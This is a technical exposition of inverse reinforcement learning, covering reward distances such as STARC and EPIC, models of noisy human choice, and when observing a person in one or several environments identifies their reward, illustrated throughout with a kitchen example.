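Sorting rewards into classes does not distinguish a small mistake from a disaster. Both (0.5, 2) and (−1, −2) have the wrong ordering, but the first only undervalues biscuits, while the second makes starving the best policy. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 proof that two rewards with different orderings must rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, unless one of the rewards gives all policies the same value. Even a slightly wrong recovered reward will therefore reverse some comparison, and what matters is how much true reward could be lost as a result.

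The Euclidean distance between two rewards (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) doesn't reliably indicate whether they rank policies the same way. The rewards (0.01, 0.02) and (−0.01, −0.02) are only 0.045 apart, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders, while (1, 2) and (100, 200) are 221 apart and rank them identically.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances designed to avoid this. One member of the family works like this in the kitchen:

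1. Remove the differences that come from shaping and redistribution. Choose a reference policy, such as always going without. For each action, calculate how much the person gains by taking it once and then returning to the reference policy, compared with following the reference policy throughout. For the reward (a, b), this gives a for the biscuit, 0.9b for waiting and 0 for going without. R* becomes (1, 1.8, 0).
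2. Normalise, which removes the scale. The length of this list is √(1² + 1.8²) = 2.06, and dividing by it gives (0.49, 0.87, 0).
3. Do the same for the other reward, take the ordinary distance between the two lists and halve it.

For (−1, 2), the second list is (−0.49, 0.87, 0). The lists are 0.97 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.49. Here is how several candidates compare with R* = (1, 2):

| Recovered reward | Ranking of the options | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
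|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 200) | meal, biscuit, nothing | 221 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2) | meal, biscuit, nothing | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| (0, 1) | meal, then biscuit and nothing tied | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 2) | meal, nothing, biscuit | 2 | 0.49 |
| (0, 0) | all tied | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −2) | nothing, biscuit, meal | 4.5 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means the two rewards order policies the same way, and 1 means they order them in opposite ways. The distance between a reward that makes all policies equally good and any reward that does not is exactly 0.5. Two rewards that both discriminate between policies can also be 0.5 apart. If the angle between their directions after the first step is θ, the STARC distance is sin(θ/2), which is 0.5 at 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe 0.5 as roughly the distance between rewards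 at right angles, but their own formula gives 0.71 for that case.

The exact distances depend on which version of STARC is used. With a reference policy that picks among the three options at random, (−1, 2) is 0.46 from R* instead of 0.49. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any one environment all STARC distances agree up to constant factors, so the choice of version matters little for theory.

### What the distance implies about regret

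Suppose a machine replaces policy π₁ with policy π₂ because the recovered reward ranks π₂ at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss, measured by R*, is limited:

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

Here J is the value under R*, the bracket is the gap between the best and the worst policy, d is the STARC distance, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. If π₁ is optimal for R* and π₂ is optimal for the recovered reward, the left side is the regret. There is also a matching lower bound, since for some pair of policies the loss is at least a fixed positive constant times the same gap and distance. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with this property must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

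Because the distance reflects worst-case regret, (−1, 2) is almost as far from R* in the table as a reward that is indifferent to everything, even though optimising it in the open kitchen causes no regret. The large distance comes from other comparisons, such as the one between the biscuit and nothing, where following the wrong reward loses 1 out of a possible 1.8. Someone who is certain that the machine will always find the best policy, and that the kitchen will never close, can ignore those comparisons. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. The bound also doesn't convert a distance into a percentage, because that would require knowing U.

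### What normalising hides

Normalising makes (1, 2) and (100, 200) equivalent, which is right for choosing between policies in the kitchen. But the distance then doesn't measure how much is at stake. Losing a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies may mean a slightly worse lunch or several deaths. A machine needs the absolute scale to decide whether the choice of lunch is worth interrupting the person for, or whose hunger to deal with first. A reward at a STARC distance of 0 may have the wrong scale.

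A single terrible option can also make serious mistakes look small. If we add a fourth action to the kitchen, setting it on fire, with a reward of −1,000 under both (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the first list becomes (1, 1.8, 0, −1,000). The second differs from it only in the sign of the first number, and the distance falls from 0.49 to 0.001. The machine still leaves the person hungry when no meal is available. That mistake is small relative to the damage from a fire, but the comparison may matter little to someone who would never consider starting one. A low distance is therefore more informative when it compares policies that somebody might really use.

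### Comparison with EPIC

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is an older and widely used distance that Adam Gleave and four colleagues proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It also begins by removing shaping, using averages over states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over transitions from that distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 when ρ = 1 to 1 when ρ = −1.

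EPIC needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities, so it does not remove redistribution. It treats the two rewards for soup and pasta as different even in a kitchen where they order all policies alike. Skalse and Abate show that, starting from any reward, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. This is a serious flaw in a fixed environment, but it is more defensible if the menu may change, since the difference between soup and pasta then matters. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate. A reward learned in the kitchen might contain an arbitrary number for fish, and EPIC would include that number when computing the distance.

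Skalse and colleagues compared STARC distances with EPIC on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. This is a moderate advantage, in a setting that suited STARC because the transition probabilities were available.

The STARC distance is harder to calculate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers had to estimate it from samples, and they left out the halving, so the scale ran from 0 to 2. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, though the true distance is 0. The estimate for a reward and its negative was 1.71 instead of 2. Two other rewards, one similar to the original and one random, fell between these values in the expected order. Researchers can use such estimates to help rank candidate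 rewards, but not to prove that one of them is right. Both distances also require R* as an input, so researchers can use them in proofs and in experiments where they chose R* themselves, but nobody can calculate them for a person whose R* is unknown.

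## What perfect and noisy behaviour reveal in one environment

An observer cannot see R* directly, so they have to work out which rewards could have produced the person's behaviour. If the person never makes a mistake, a very wide range of rewards fits. The range is much narrower if the person makes mistakes at random, in a way the observer understands.

### The inequality for perfect behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. In their simplest case, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows which action the person takes in each state. Write x for an action, so that a can go on standing for the reward of the biscuit. The derivation has four steps:

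1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For all states at once, V = R + γP_π V. Here V and R are lists with one entry per state, and P_π is the table of transition probabilities under the person's policy.
2. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The values are therefore a linear function of the rewards.
3. The policy is optimal if and only if no other action leads to better states on average. For every action x, with its own table P_x, this means P_π V ≥ P_x V in every state. The present state's reward drops out because it is the same whatever the person does.
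4. Substituting the second step into the third gives the condition:

(P_π − P_x)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action x

The observer knows everything in this condition except R, and each line is a linear inequality in R. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer also sets a lowest and a highest possible reward, the solutions form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces.

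If a person always waits in the kitchen, the condition reduces to 0.9b ≥ a, as before. Rewards (a, b) as different as (−50, 3) and (1, 1000) satisfy it, and watching for longer doesn't narrow them down, because the person does the same thing every time.

The reward (0, 0) satisfies it too, because setting R to zero makes the left side of the general condition zero in every environment and for every policy. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who doesn't care what happens. Amin and Singh show that no method can reliably recognise such people, because an indifferent person may behave exactly like someone with strong preferences. A method that always identified the indifferent person correctly would have to get the other one wrong. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

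An observer can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the person takes every optimal action some of the time. If the person always waits, the biscuit must then be strictly worse, so 0.9b > a. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines which policies are optimal under this assumption, but may not without it. Even then, behaviour rarely determines the whole policy ordering, as (1, 2) and (−1, 2) showed.

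### Choosing one reward without evidence

Most algorithms return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. For each state, their method takes the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one. It then maximises the sum of these gaps, with a cap on the rewards and a small penalty for their total size.

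Suppose the kitchen offers only the biscuit and the meal, and each reward must lie between −2 and 2. The method then maximises 0.9b − a, and with a small penalty it settles on a = −2 and b = 2. These rewards describe a person who hates biscuits as much as they love meals. If going without is a third option, the next best action can never be worth less than 0, so lowering a below 0 gains nothing. The method now returns a = 0 and b = 2, which describes someone who is indifferent to biscuits. The person behaved the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the method's rule for choosing a reward.

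A Bayesian observer starts from a prior, a judgement about how probable each reward is before seeing any behaviour. A popular choice makes all rewards between −1 and 1 equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this prior can still make some policies more probable than others. In the three-option kitchen, with the reward for going without fixed at 0, it gives the biscuit a 39% chance of being the best option, the meal 36% and going without 25%.

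The prior also determines what the behaviour leaves open. Lazzati and Metelli show that an observer minimises expected regret by optimising the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour, weighted by the prior. For a person who always waits, that average is about (−0.25, 0.55). Optimising it, like optimising (−1, 2), leaves the person hungry when the kitchen closes. The observer has never seen this person choose between a biscuit and nothing, so the dislike of biscuits comes from the prior alone.

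Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that makes all policies equally probable. Under this prior, the average reward is 1 for each action the person took and 0 for the alternatives in the same states. They prove that a policy that optimises this reward is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. In other environments, optimising it amounts to a form of imitation. It rewards waiting itself, so a machine that optimises it still waits in the slow kitchen, where the meal takes twenty steps. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every arrow action in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the resulting policy replayed the demonstrated actions as far as possible.

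A more cautious observer can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all rewards that fit the observed behaviour. This avoids relying on a single reward, but Lazzati and Metelli note that it can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

### Two models of random error

Now let the person make mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses action x in state s with probability

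π(x | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, x)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, x′)), with the sum taken over all actions x′

Here Q\* is the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 0 they would choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal behaviour. In the kitchen with two options, R\* = (1, 2) and β = 1, waiting has a weight of exp(1.8) = 6.05 and the biscuit exp(1) = 2.72, so the person waits 6.05 / 8.77 = 69% of the time.

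There is something odd about this model when a person faces several choices in a row. They judge each option as if they were going to act perfectly afterwards, and then they don't. The maximum causal entropy model avoids this by treating randomness as part of what the person is after. The person maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (Rₜ + αH(π(· | sₜ))) ]

where α is a positive weight and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 for a certain choice and log 2, or 0.69, for a coin toss. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value in place of Q\*:

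Q_soft(s, x) = E[ R(s, x, s′) + γα log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, x′)/α) ]

Skalse and Abate justify rewarding entropy in a model of human behaviour, even though hardly anyone tries to be unpredictable. Rewarding entropy roughly captures a preference for plans that don't depend on getting every step right. For example, a traveller who knows they might miss a connection may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, although a perfect traveller would take the faster route.

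In the kitchen, the two models make the same predictions as long as the person makes only one choice. Suppose instead that the person, after waiting, chooses between two dishes, each worth 2. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the person still waits 69% of the time, because the best dish is still worth 2. In the causal entropy model with α = 1, the choice of dishes is worth 2 + log 2 = 2.69, so waiting is worth 2.42 and the person waits 81% of the time.

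Economists derive the same probabilities without assuming that people make mistakes. In their model, each option has a regular reward plus a random bonus that changes from one occasion to the next. The person sees the bonus before choosing, but the observer does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this model produces the same behaviour as the causal entropy model, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from states and actions, however much data they have.

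A machine may still need to act differently depending on why the person sometimes takes the biscuit. If taking it is a mistake, the machine should serve the meal every time. If the person takes it because they really feel like one that day, always serving the meal gives them an average reward of 1.8, while letting them choose gives log(6.05 + 2.72) = 2.17. The observer has to decide on other grounds whether an unusual choice is a mistake or a preference.

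### Every reward that fits a noisy policy

In the causal entropy model, the log-probability of an action, multiplied by α, equals the action's soft value minus the value of the state. The observer can estimate the left side by counting choices. The right side contains the reward, mixed up with the value of present and future states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separated the two and found every reward that fits a given policy:

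r(s, x) = α log π(x | s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s′) ]

The function v can assign any number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of v gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal, and that v is then the person's value function. Behaviour determines the first term but provides no information about the other terms, which are a case of potential shaping with −v as the potential.

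To apply the formula to the kitchen, let v be 0 once the episode has ended. There is only one thing to do at the table, so the log-probability there is log 1 = 0 and the meal's reward b equals v(table). The remaining two rewards are:

- biscuit: a = log 0.31 + v(start) = −1.17 + v(start)
- deciding to wait: 0 = log 0.69 + v(start) − 0.9b = −0.37 + v(start) − 0.9b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.9b − a = 0.8. Both the true pair (1, 2), with v(start) = 2.17, and the pair (10, 12), with v(start) = 11.17, satisfy this. Shaping turns the first pair into the second if the potential is −9 at the start and −10 at the table. The biscuit then earns 1 + 9 = 10, the meal earns 2 + 10 = 12, and deciding to wait still earns 0 − 0.9 × 10 + 9 = 0.

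The two pairs agree about every policy in this kitchen, but they represent different preferences. If the meal took two steps to arrive, and the extra step earned nothing under either reward, waiting would be worth 1.62 under the first pair, which is more than the biscuit, and 9.72 under the second, which is slightly less than the biscuit. Observing the person in a second kitchen with this longer wait could therefore distinguish the pairs.

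With 10 states and 4 actions, a noisy policy has 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The reward also has 30 dimensions that affect the ordering of policies, and only the ten values of v remain free. Skalse and Abate prove that both noisy models determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution over next states. A reward recovered from unlimited data under either model therefore has a STARC distance of 0 from R\* in the same environment.

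Economists knew most of this earlier. Kang traces the result to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones.

### Ways of fixing the free part

The simplest choice is to set v to 0 everywhere, which makes each action's reward its log-probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this reward always fits. In the kitchen, it is −1.17 for the biscuit, −0.37 for deciding to wait and 0 for the meal. Lazzati and Metelli find that, under their prior and up to rescaling, this reward is the average of all the rewards that fit the causal entropy model. It is convenient, but it only reflects how often the person took each action.

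Economists usually pick one action in each state, called an anchor, and assume a value for its reward. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. In the kitchen, the anchor can be going without food, with a reward of 0. A person with R\* = (1, 2) and β = 1 then waits 62% of the time, takes the biscuit 28% of the time and goes without 10% of the time. The biscuit is worth log(0.278/0.102) = 1 more than going without, and waiting is worth log(0.619/0.102) = 1.8 more, so a = 1 and b = 2. The pair (10, 12) now fits only if going without is worth 9.

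Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is true in the kitchen where the observer watched the person. But the person's behaviour is no evidence that going hungry is worth 0, or that waiting is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and a machine that uses the reward in another environment will act on these assumptions there too.

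A more sophisticated algorithm can't solve this problem. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, trains a classifier to distinguish the person's steps from the machine's, and tries to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. Kang shows that when transitions are predictable, the method's combined score is just the log-probability of the person's action, even if training succeeds completely. Separating the true reward from that score requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

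Cao and colleagues prove that the way a person's behaviour changes as a deadline approaches can reveal the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the person's possible routes must differ enough in how long they spend in each state. Suppose the kitchen closes after the next step, so that waiting now brings nothing. The person then chooses between options worth a and 0. A person with a = 1 still waits 27% of the time, while a person with a = 10 waits about once in 22,000 occasions.

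### Why mistakes tell more than perfection

A perfect person always chooses the better option, however small the difference in value. They wait whether waiting is better by 0.8 or by 800. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the biscuit 31% of the time in the first case and practically never in the second, so we can infer how much better waiting is from how often they take the biscuit.

Leaving ties aside, a perfect person in the two-option kitchen either always waits or always takes the biscuit, so an observer can learn at most one bit, however long they watch. A noisy person may take the biscuit with any frequency between 0 and 1, and each further observation sharpens the estimate of that frequency.

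*Human irrationality* (2021) reports the same effect for systematic biases. In three test environments, some irrational simulated people revealed more about their reward than rational ones did, if the robot had the correct model of each. In one example, a rational person behaves the same way whatever the reward is, while a short-sighted person's behaviour varies with it. The paper also proves that some kinds of irrationality can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour. It presents this as good news, since learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational.

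Too much or too little noise makes the reward harder to estimate. With β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, so the observer learns nothing. With β = 10, the person mistakenly takes the biscuit about once in 3,000 choices, so the observer would probably wait a long time to see a mistake. When there are two options and β is known, the observer can estimate the difference in value most precisely if the person makes a mistake about one time in twelve.

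Noise also helps the observer learn where actions lead, because a noisy person occasionally tries every action, including those a perfect person would never take. Cao and colleagues point out that, as long as every state is reachable from every other, an observer who watches long enough can estimate all the transition probabilities as well as the policy.

### When β is unknown

So far the observer has known that β = 1. If they don't, the 69% only tells them that

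β × (0.9b − a) = 0.8

The difference in value is 0.8 if β = 1, 8 if β = 0.1 and 0.08 if β = 10, so a careless person (low β) with a lot at stake behaves exactly like a careful person (high β) with little at stake.

The observer can still rank all the policies in the kitchen without knowing β. With going without at 0, the observed frequencies give βa = 1 and β × 0.9b = 1.8, so the biscuit is worth 56% as much as waiting whatever β is, and the ranking depends on that ratio. The same holds in the causal entropy model, because multiplying both the reward and α by the same number doesn't change the best policy. An unknown β therefore adds only positive scaling to the list of changes that the observer cannot detect from behaviour.

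The observer cannot recover the absolute size of the stakes. Many methods in effect set β to 1 for everyone, which assumes that people who make fewer mistakes care more.

### What a finite sample adds

Suppose the observer has watched only 100 separate choices, and the person waited 69 times. The estimated log-odds of waiting, the logarithm of the ratio of waits to biscuits, is log(69/31) = 0.80. Its standard error is √(1/69 + 1/31) = 0.22, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.22.

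With β = 1, the observer can thus be fairly sure that waiting is better, but not by how much. Even if they knew that a = 1, the meal could be worth anything between about 1.5 and 2.5. This interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes 400 choices. With more data, the estimate narrows to the line 0.9b − a = 0.8, but the observer still can't tell where on that line the person's values of a and b lie.

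Rare actions cause most of the uncertainty in the estimates. In the kitchen with three options, 100 choices might consist of 62 waits, 28 biscuits and 10 choices of nothing. The estimated gap between the biscuit and nothing is then 1.03, but the interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.75, mainly because nothing was chosen only 10 times. Lazzati and Metelli prove a general guarantee of this kind for the average rewards they compute. The amount of data it requires grows with 1/(ε²p), where ε is the error the observer will accept and p is a lower limit on the probability of the rarest action. For a perfect person, their method needs only one observation of each state the person visits, but perfect behaviour reveals less about the reward.

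If the person waited on all 100 occasions, the estimated log-odds would be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by replacing any frequency below a chosen threshold with that threshold. The biscuit's estimated reward then depends on the observer's choice of threshold: it is log 0.01 = −4.6 with a threshold of 1%, and −6.9 with 0.1%. Reporting a bound would be more accurate. After 100 waits in a row, the probability of taking the biscuit is below about 3% with 95% confidence, so for β = 1 the meal's reward is higher by at least about 3.5.

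In longer tasks, an error in the estimated policy carries over into the reward that the observer computes from it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives guarantees for this two-stage calculation that account for the dependence between successive steps of an episode.

### If the errors have another form

All of these results assume that the person's errors follow the model, and even the choice between the two standard models can change the inferred reward. Suppose again that the person in the kitchen with two equally good dishes waits 69% of the time. An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 concludes that 0.9b − a = 0.8. An observer who uses the causal entropy model with α = 1 attributes part of the waiting to the value of having a choice, and concludes that 0.9b − a is only about 0.18.

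Errors mislead the observer more if they are not random. Suppose the person's reward is still (1, 2), but the smell of biscuits tempts them into taking one 60% of the time. The usual calculation gives 0.9b − a = log(40/60) = −0.41. The observer wrongly concludes that the person prefers the biscuit, and grows more confident with further observation.

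## Observing the person in several environments

Even if the person's mistakes follow the assumed model exactly, watching the person in one kitchen cannot distinguish the rewards (1, 2) from (10, 12). Both pairs satisfy 0.9b − a = 0.8, so the person waits 69% of the time under either. A machine that adopts the wrong pair does no harm in that kitchen, but it may do harm in another. Cao and colleagues recall that the economist Robert Lucas raised the same worry about economic models in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to their old behaviour predicts their new behaviour poorly.

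A second kitchen can separate the pairs. Suppose the meal now takes two steps to arrive, which lowers its present value to 0.81b and leaves the biscuit as it was. A person with (1, 2) still waits 65% of the time, while a person with (10, 12) waits only 43% of the time. If the observer sees 65%, the log-odds are 0.62, and the two kitchens together give

0.9b − a = 0.8

0.81b − a = 0.62

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.09b = 0.18, so b = 2 and a = 1. If β is unknown, the right-hand sides become 0.8/β and 0.62/β, and the observer learns only the ratio b/a = 2.

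This calculation assumes that the extra step of waiting is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If it has a reward w, the second equation becomes 0.81b + 0.9w − a = 0.62, and the solution is b = 2 + 10w and a = 1 + 9w. With w = −0.1, a mild dislike of sitting around, the meal is worth 1 and the biscuit 0.1, so the meal is worth ten biscuits instead of two. Kitchens with even longer waits don't help, because changing w and adjusting a and b to match is a case of potential shaping, which leaves the person's behaviour the same however long the wait is.

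Varying something other than the wait works better. Suppose the kitchen still serves after one step but loses one order in nine. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 8/9 × b = 0.8b, and the log-odds fall to 0.6. Comparing this with the original kitchen gives b = 2 however the person feels about waiting, provided that they know the odds and don't mind the disappointment itself.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

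Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about a reward into a part that is only notation and a part that experiments can remove. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and call two of them behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, gives an equivalent reward. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent because subtracting 1 from each value in the first and dividing by 3 gives the second. Potential shaping is excluded because, unless the potential is constant, it makes the reward depend on the next state as well.

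Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also count the constant reward as an example of it, because no series of experiments can rule that reward out.

The remaining unidentifiability is experimental. Each environment where the observer watches the person has its own feasible set, and the true reward must lie in all of them. The feasible set for all the environments together is therefore the intersection of these sets, which can shrink but never grow as the observer adds environments.

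This works even with a person who never makes mistakes. In one kitchen, this person always waits, and the observer learns only that 0.9b ≥ a. If the observer lengthens the wait step by step, a person with rewards (1, 2) keeps waiting when the meal takes six steps, because 0.9⁶ × 2 ≈ 1.06, and takes the biscuit when it takes seven, because 0.9⁷ × 2 ≈ 0.96. If waiting itself has no reward and the person is not indifferent, the meal must be worth between 1.88 and 2.09 biscuits.

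Amin and Singh prove that if an observer can choose any transition probabilities, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. They also show that if the observer must choose from a given list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is within logarithmic factors of the best possible selection.

### Counting surprises over a series of tasks

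A machine that works for someone every day does not design its own tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who has the same unknown reward θ in every task, while each task adds its own known reward R. For example, a car might earn R for parking in a narrow space, while θ covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The person always acts optimally for θ + R.

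If the machine can choose the tasks, it can use the known reward R to measure the unknown reward θ. Suppose every state offers two actions, staying there forever or moving to a reference state worth 0. The person stays if θ + R is positive in that state and leaves if it is negative. By raising or lowering R in each state after each demonstration, the machine can run a binary search on all states at once. If every θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate each of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. This also determines the scale of θ, which behaviour without a known R cannot do.

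If the machine cannot choose the tasks, it proposes a policy for each one. When the policy loses more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the rewards still in the running, and acts on the reward at its centre. A surprise shows that the centre was wrong and rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane through it. The machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d unknown numbers in the reward, each surprise reduces the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). Rewards close to the true one always survive, so the shrinking has to stop, and the number of surprises is at most

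2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

This holds even if an adversary picks the tasks. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1,065 surprises, which is a lot for one person. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number of surprises is at least proportional to d log(1/ε) for any algorithm, so it may be possible to lower the limit, but not to a handful.

A machine can stop surprising the person without having learned their reward θ. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while knowing little about θ. Amin and colleagues show that once the machine would not surprise the person on any possible task, it has found θ to within ε. The machine cannot reach this point by itself if somebody else sets the tasks. The result also assumes that the person notices bad policies. They defend this assumption on the grounds that a loss nobody recognises should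 arguably not count as a mistake.

### When two environments are enough

Observing a noisy person who follows the causal entropy model in one environment determines the reward except for a free value v(s) for each state. Observing them in a second environment gives another expression for the reward, with its own free values. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two expressions must agree for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments are different enough, this agreement determines the reward up to a constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both.

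Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test of whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant. For each action x, the observer places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₓ and I − γ₂T²ₓ side by side, where T¹ₓ and T²ₓ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. The observer then stacks these pairs vertically for all actions. With |S| states, the reward can be identified up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning it has that many linearly independent columns. The test doesn't require data on behaviour, so the observer can run it before watching anyone.

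In all 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states each, the rank was 35, the value needed to pass the test. On a grid with 100 cells, raising the chance of a random slip from 20% to 40% was enough to pass it.

Two discount factors in a single environment can also be enough. In the original kitchen, a person with a discount factor of 0.8 gives the equation 0.8b − a = 0.6. Combined with 0.9b − a = 0.8, this gives a = 1 and b = 2. Rolland and colleagues show that this works only if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. The observer also needs two people who want the same things but differ in patience, and must know each person's discount factor.

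Some rewards remain hidden no matter how many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a feature that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A person may be happier on sunny days, but they cannot change the weather, so that happiness never affects their choices. Not knowing this part of the reward is harmless as long as the machine cannot affect the feature either.

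A machine doesn't always need the full reward to act optimally in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which shows whether every reward that fits two observed environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a third. Roughly, this holds if watching the person in the third would add no new information. They tried this on a grid where wind pushes the traveller. The wind made the reward unidentifiable, but after observing four simulated people under different wind patterns, they could compute optimal behaviour under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, random changes in productivity also made the reward unidentifiable. They could recover it exactly after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and new investment.

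These results assume the person's policy is known, but an observer has to estimate it. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may then be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the policy become large errors in the reward. The two kitchens above are a bad case because their equations differ by only 0.09b, so an error in the log-odds produces an error eleven times as large in b. To know b to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, the observer would need about 17,000 choices in each kitchen. If the second kitchen takes twenty steps instead of two, about 240 choices in each are enough.

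### Choosing where to watch next

Choosing a better environment can thus help far more than collecting more data in a poor one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments when demonstrations are hard to collect. The learner has a fixed list of environments, such as a driving simulator with various road conditions. In each round, it picks one and receives one or more demonstrations there. The method assumes that the person follows the causal entropy model with a known amount of noise, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

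The learner judges an environment by how strongly the person's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward. In the original kitchen, raising b by 1 and a by 0.9 changes nothing, so more demonstrations there tell the learner nothing about that combination. A matrix H_P records this sensitivity for each environment P and each direction in which the reward could change. The learner adds up these matrices for all the rounds so far to get H, and then computes the gain from each environment:

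gain(P) = ‖ H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2) ‖

The gain is large if behaviour in P depends on a part of the reward that earlier demonstrations reveal little about. The learner observes the person wherever the gain is largest. After 100 choices in the one-step kitchen and 100 in the two-step kitchen, another choice in either has a gain of 0.01, while a choice in the twenty-step kitchen has a gain of 1.3.

The true sensitivities depend on the reward, which the learner doesn't know, so it approximates them using its current estimate of the reward. Early on, that estimate may be far off, so the method starts with a warm-up in which the learner visits all the environments in turn. After that, the learner chooses which environment to visit.

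Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst loss in any environment on the list then falls in proportion to

d_U × d⋆ / N

up to logarithmic factors. N is the total number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of dimensions of the reward that the listed environments can jointly reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects the randomness of the transitions. The guarantee requires that the warm-up take no more than half of the rounds and that the learner not collect too many demonstrations per round. A longer list lengthens the warm-up but doesn't otherwise slow the learning.

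For an environment not on the list, the bound has a second term, which covers the parts of the reward that matter there but do not affect behaviour in any listed environment. Reducing this term requires a better list of environments rather than more demonstrations.

The experiments used simulated people. In one set, Villin and colleagues built lists of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. On some lists the environments all differed from one another by similar amounts, while on others a few differed much more from the rest. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

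| How the learner used its demonstrations | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then choosing by gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Visiting the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferring a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

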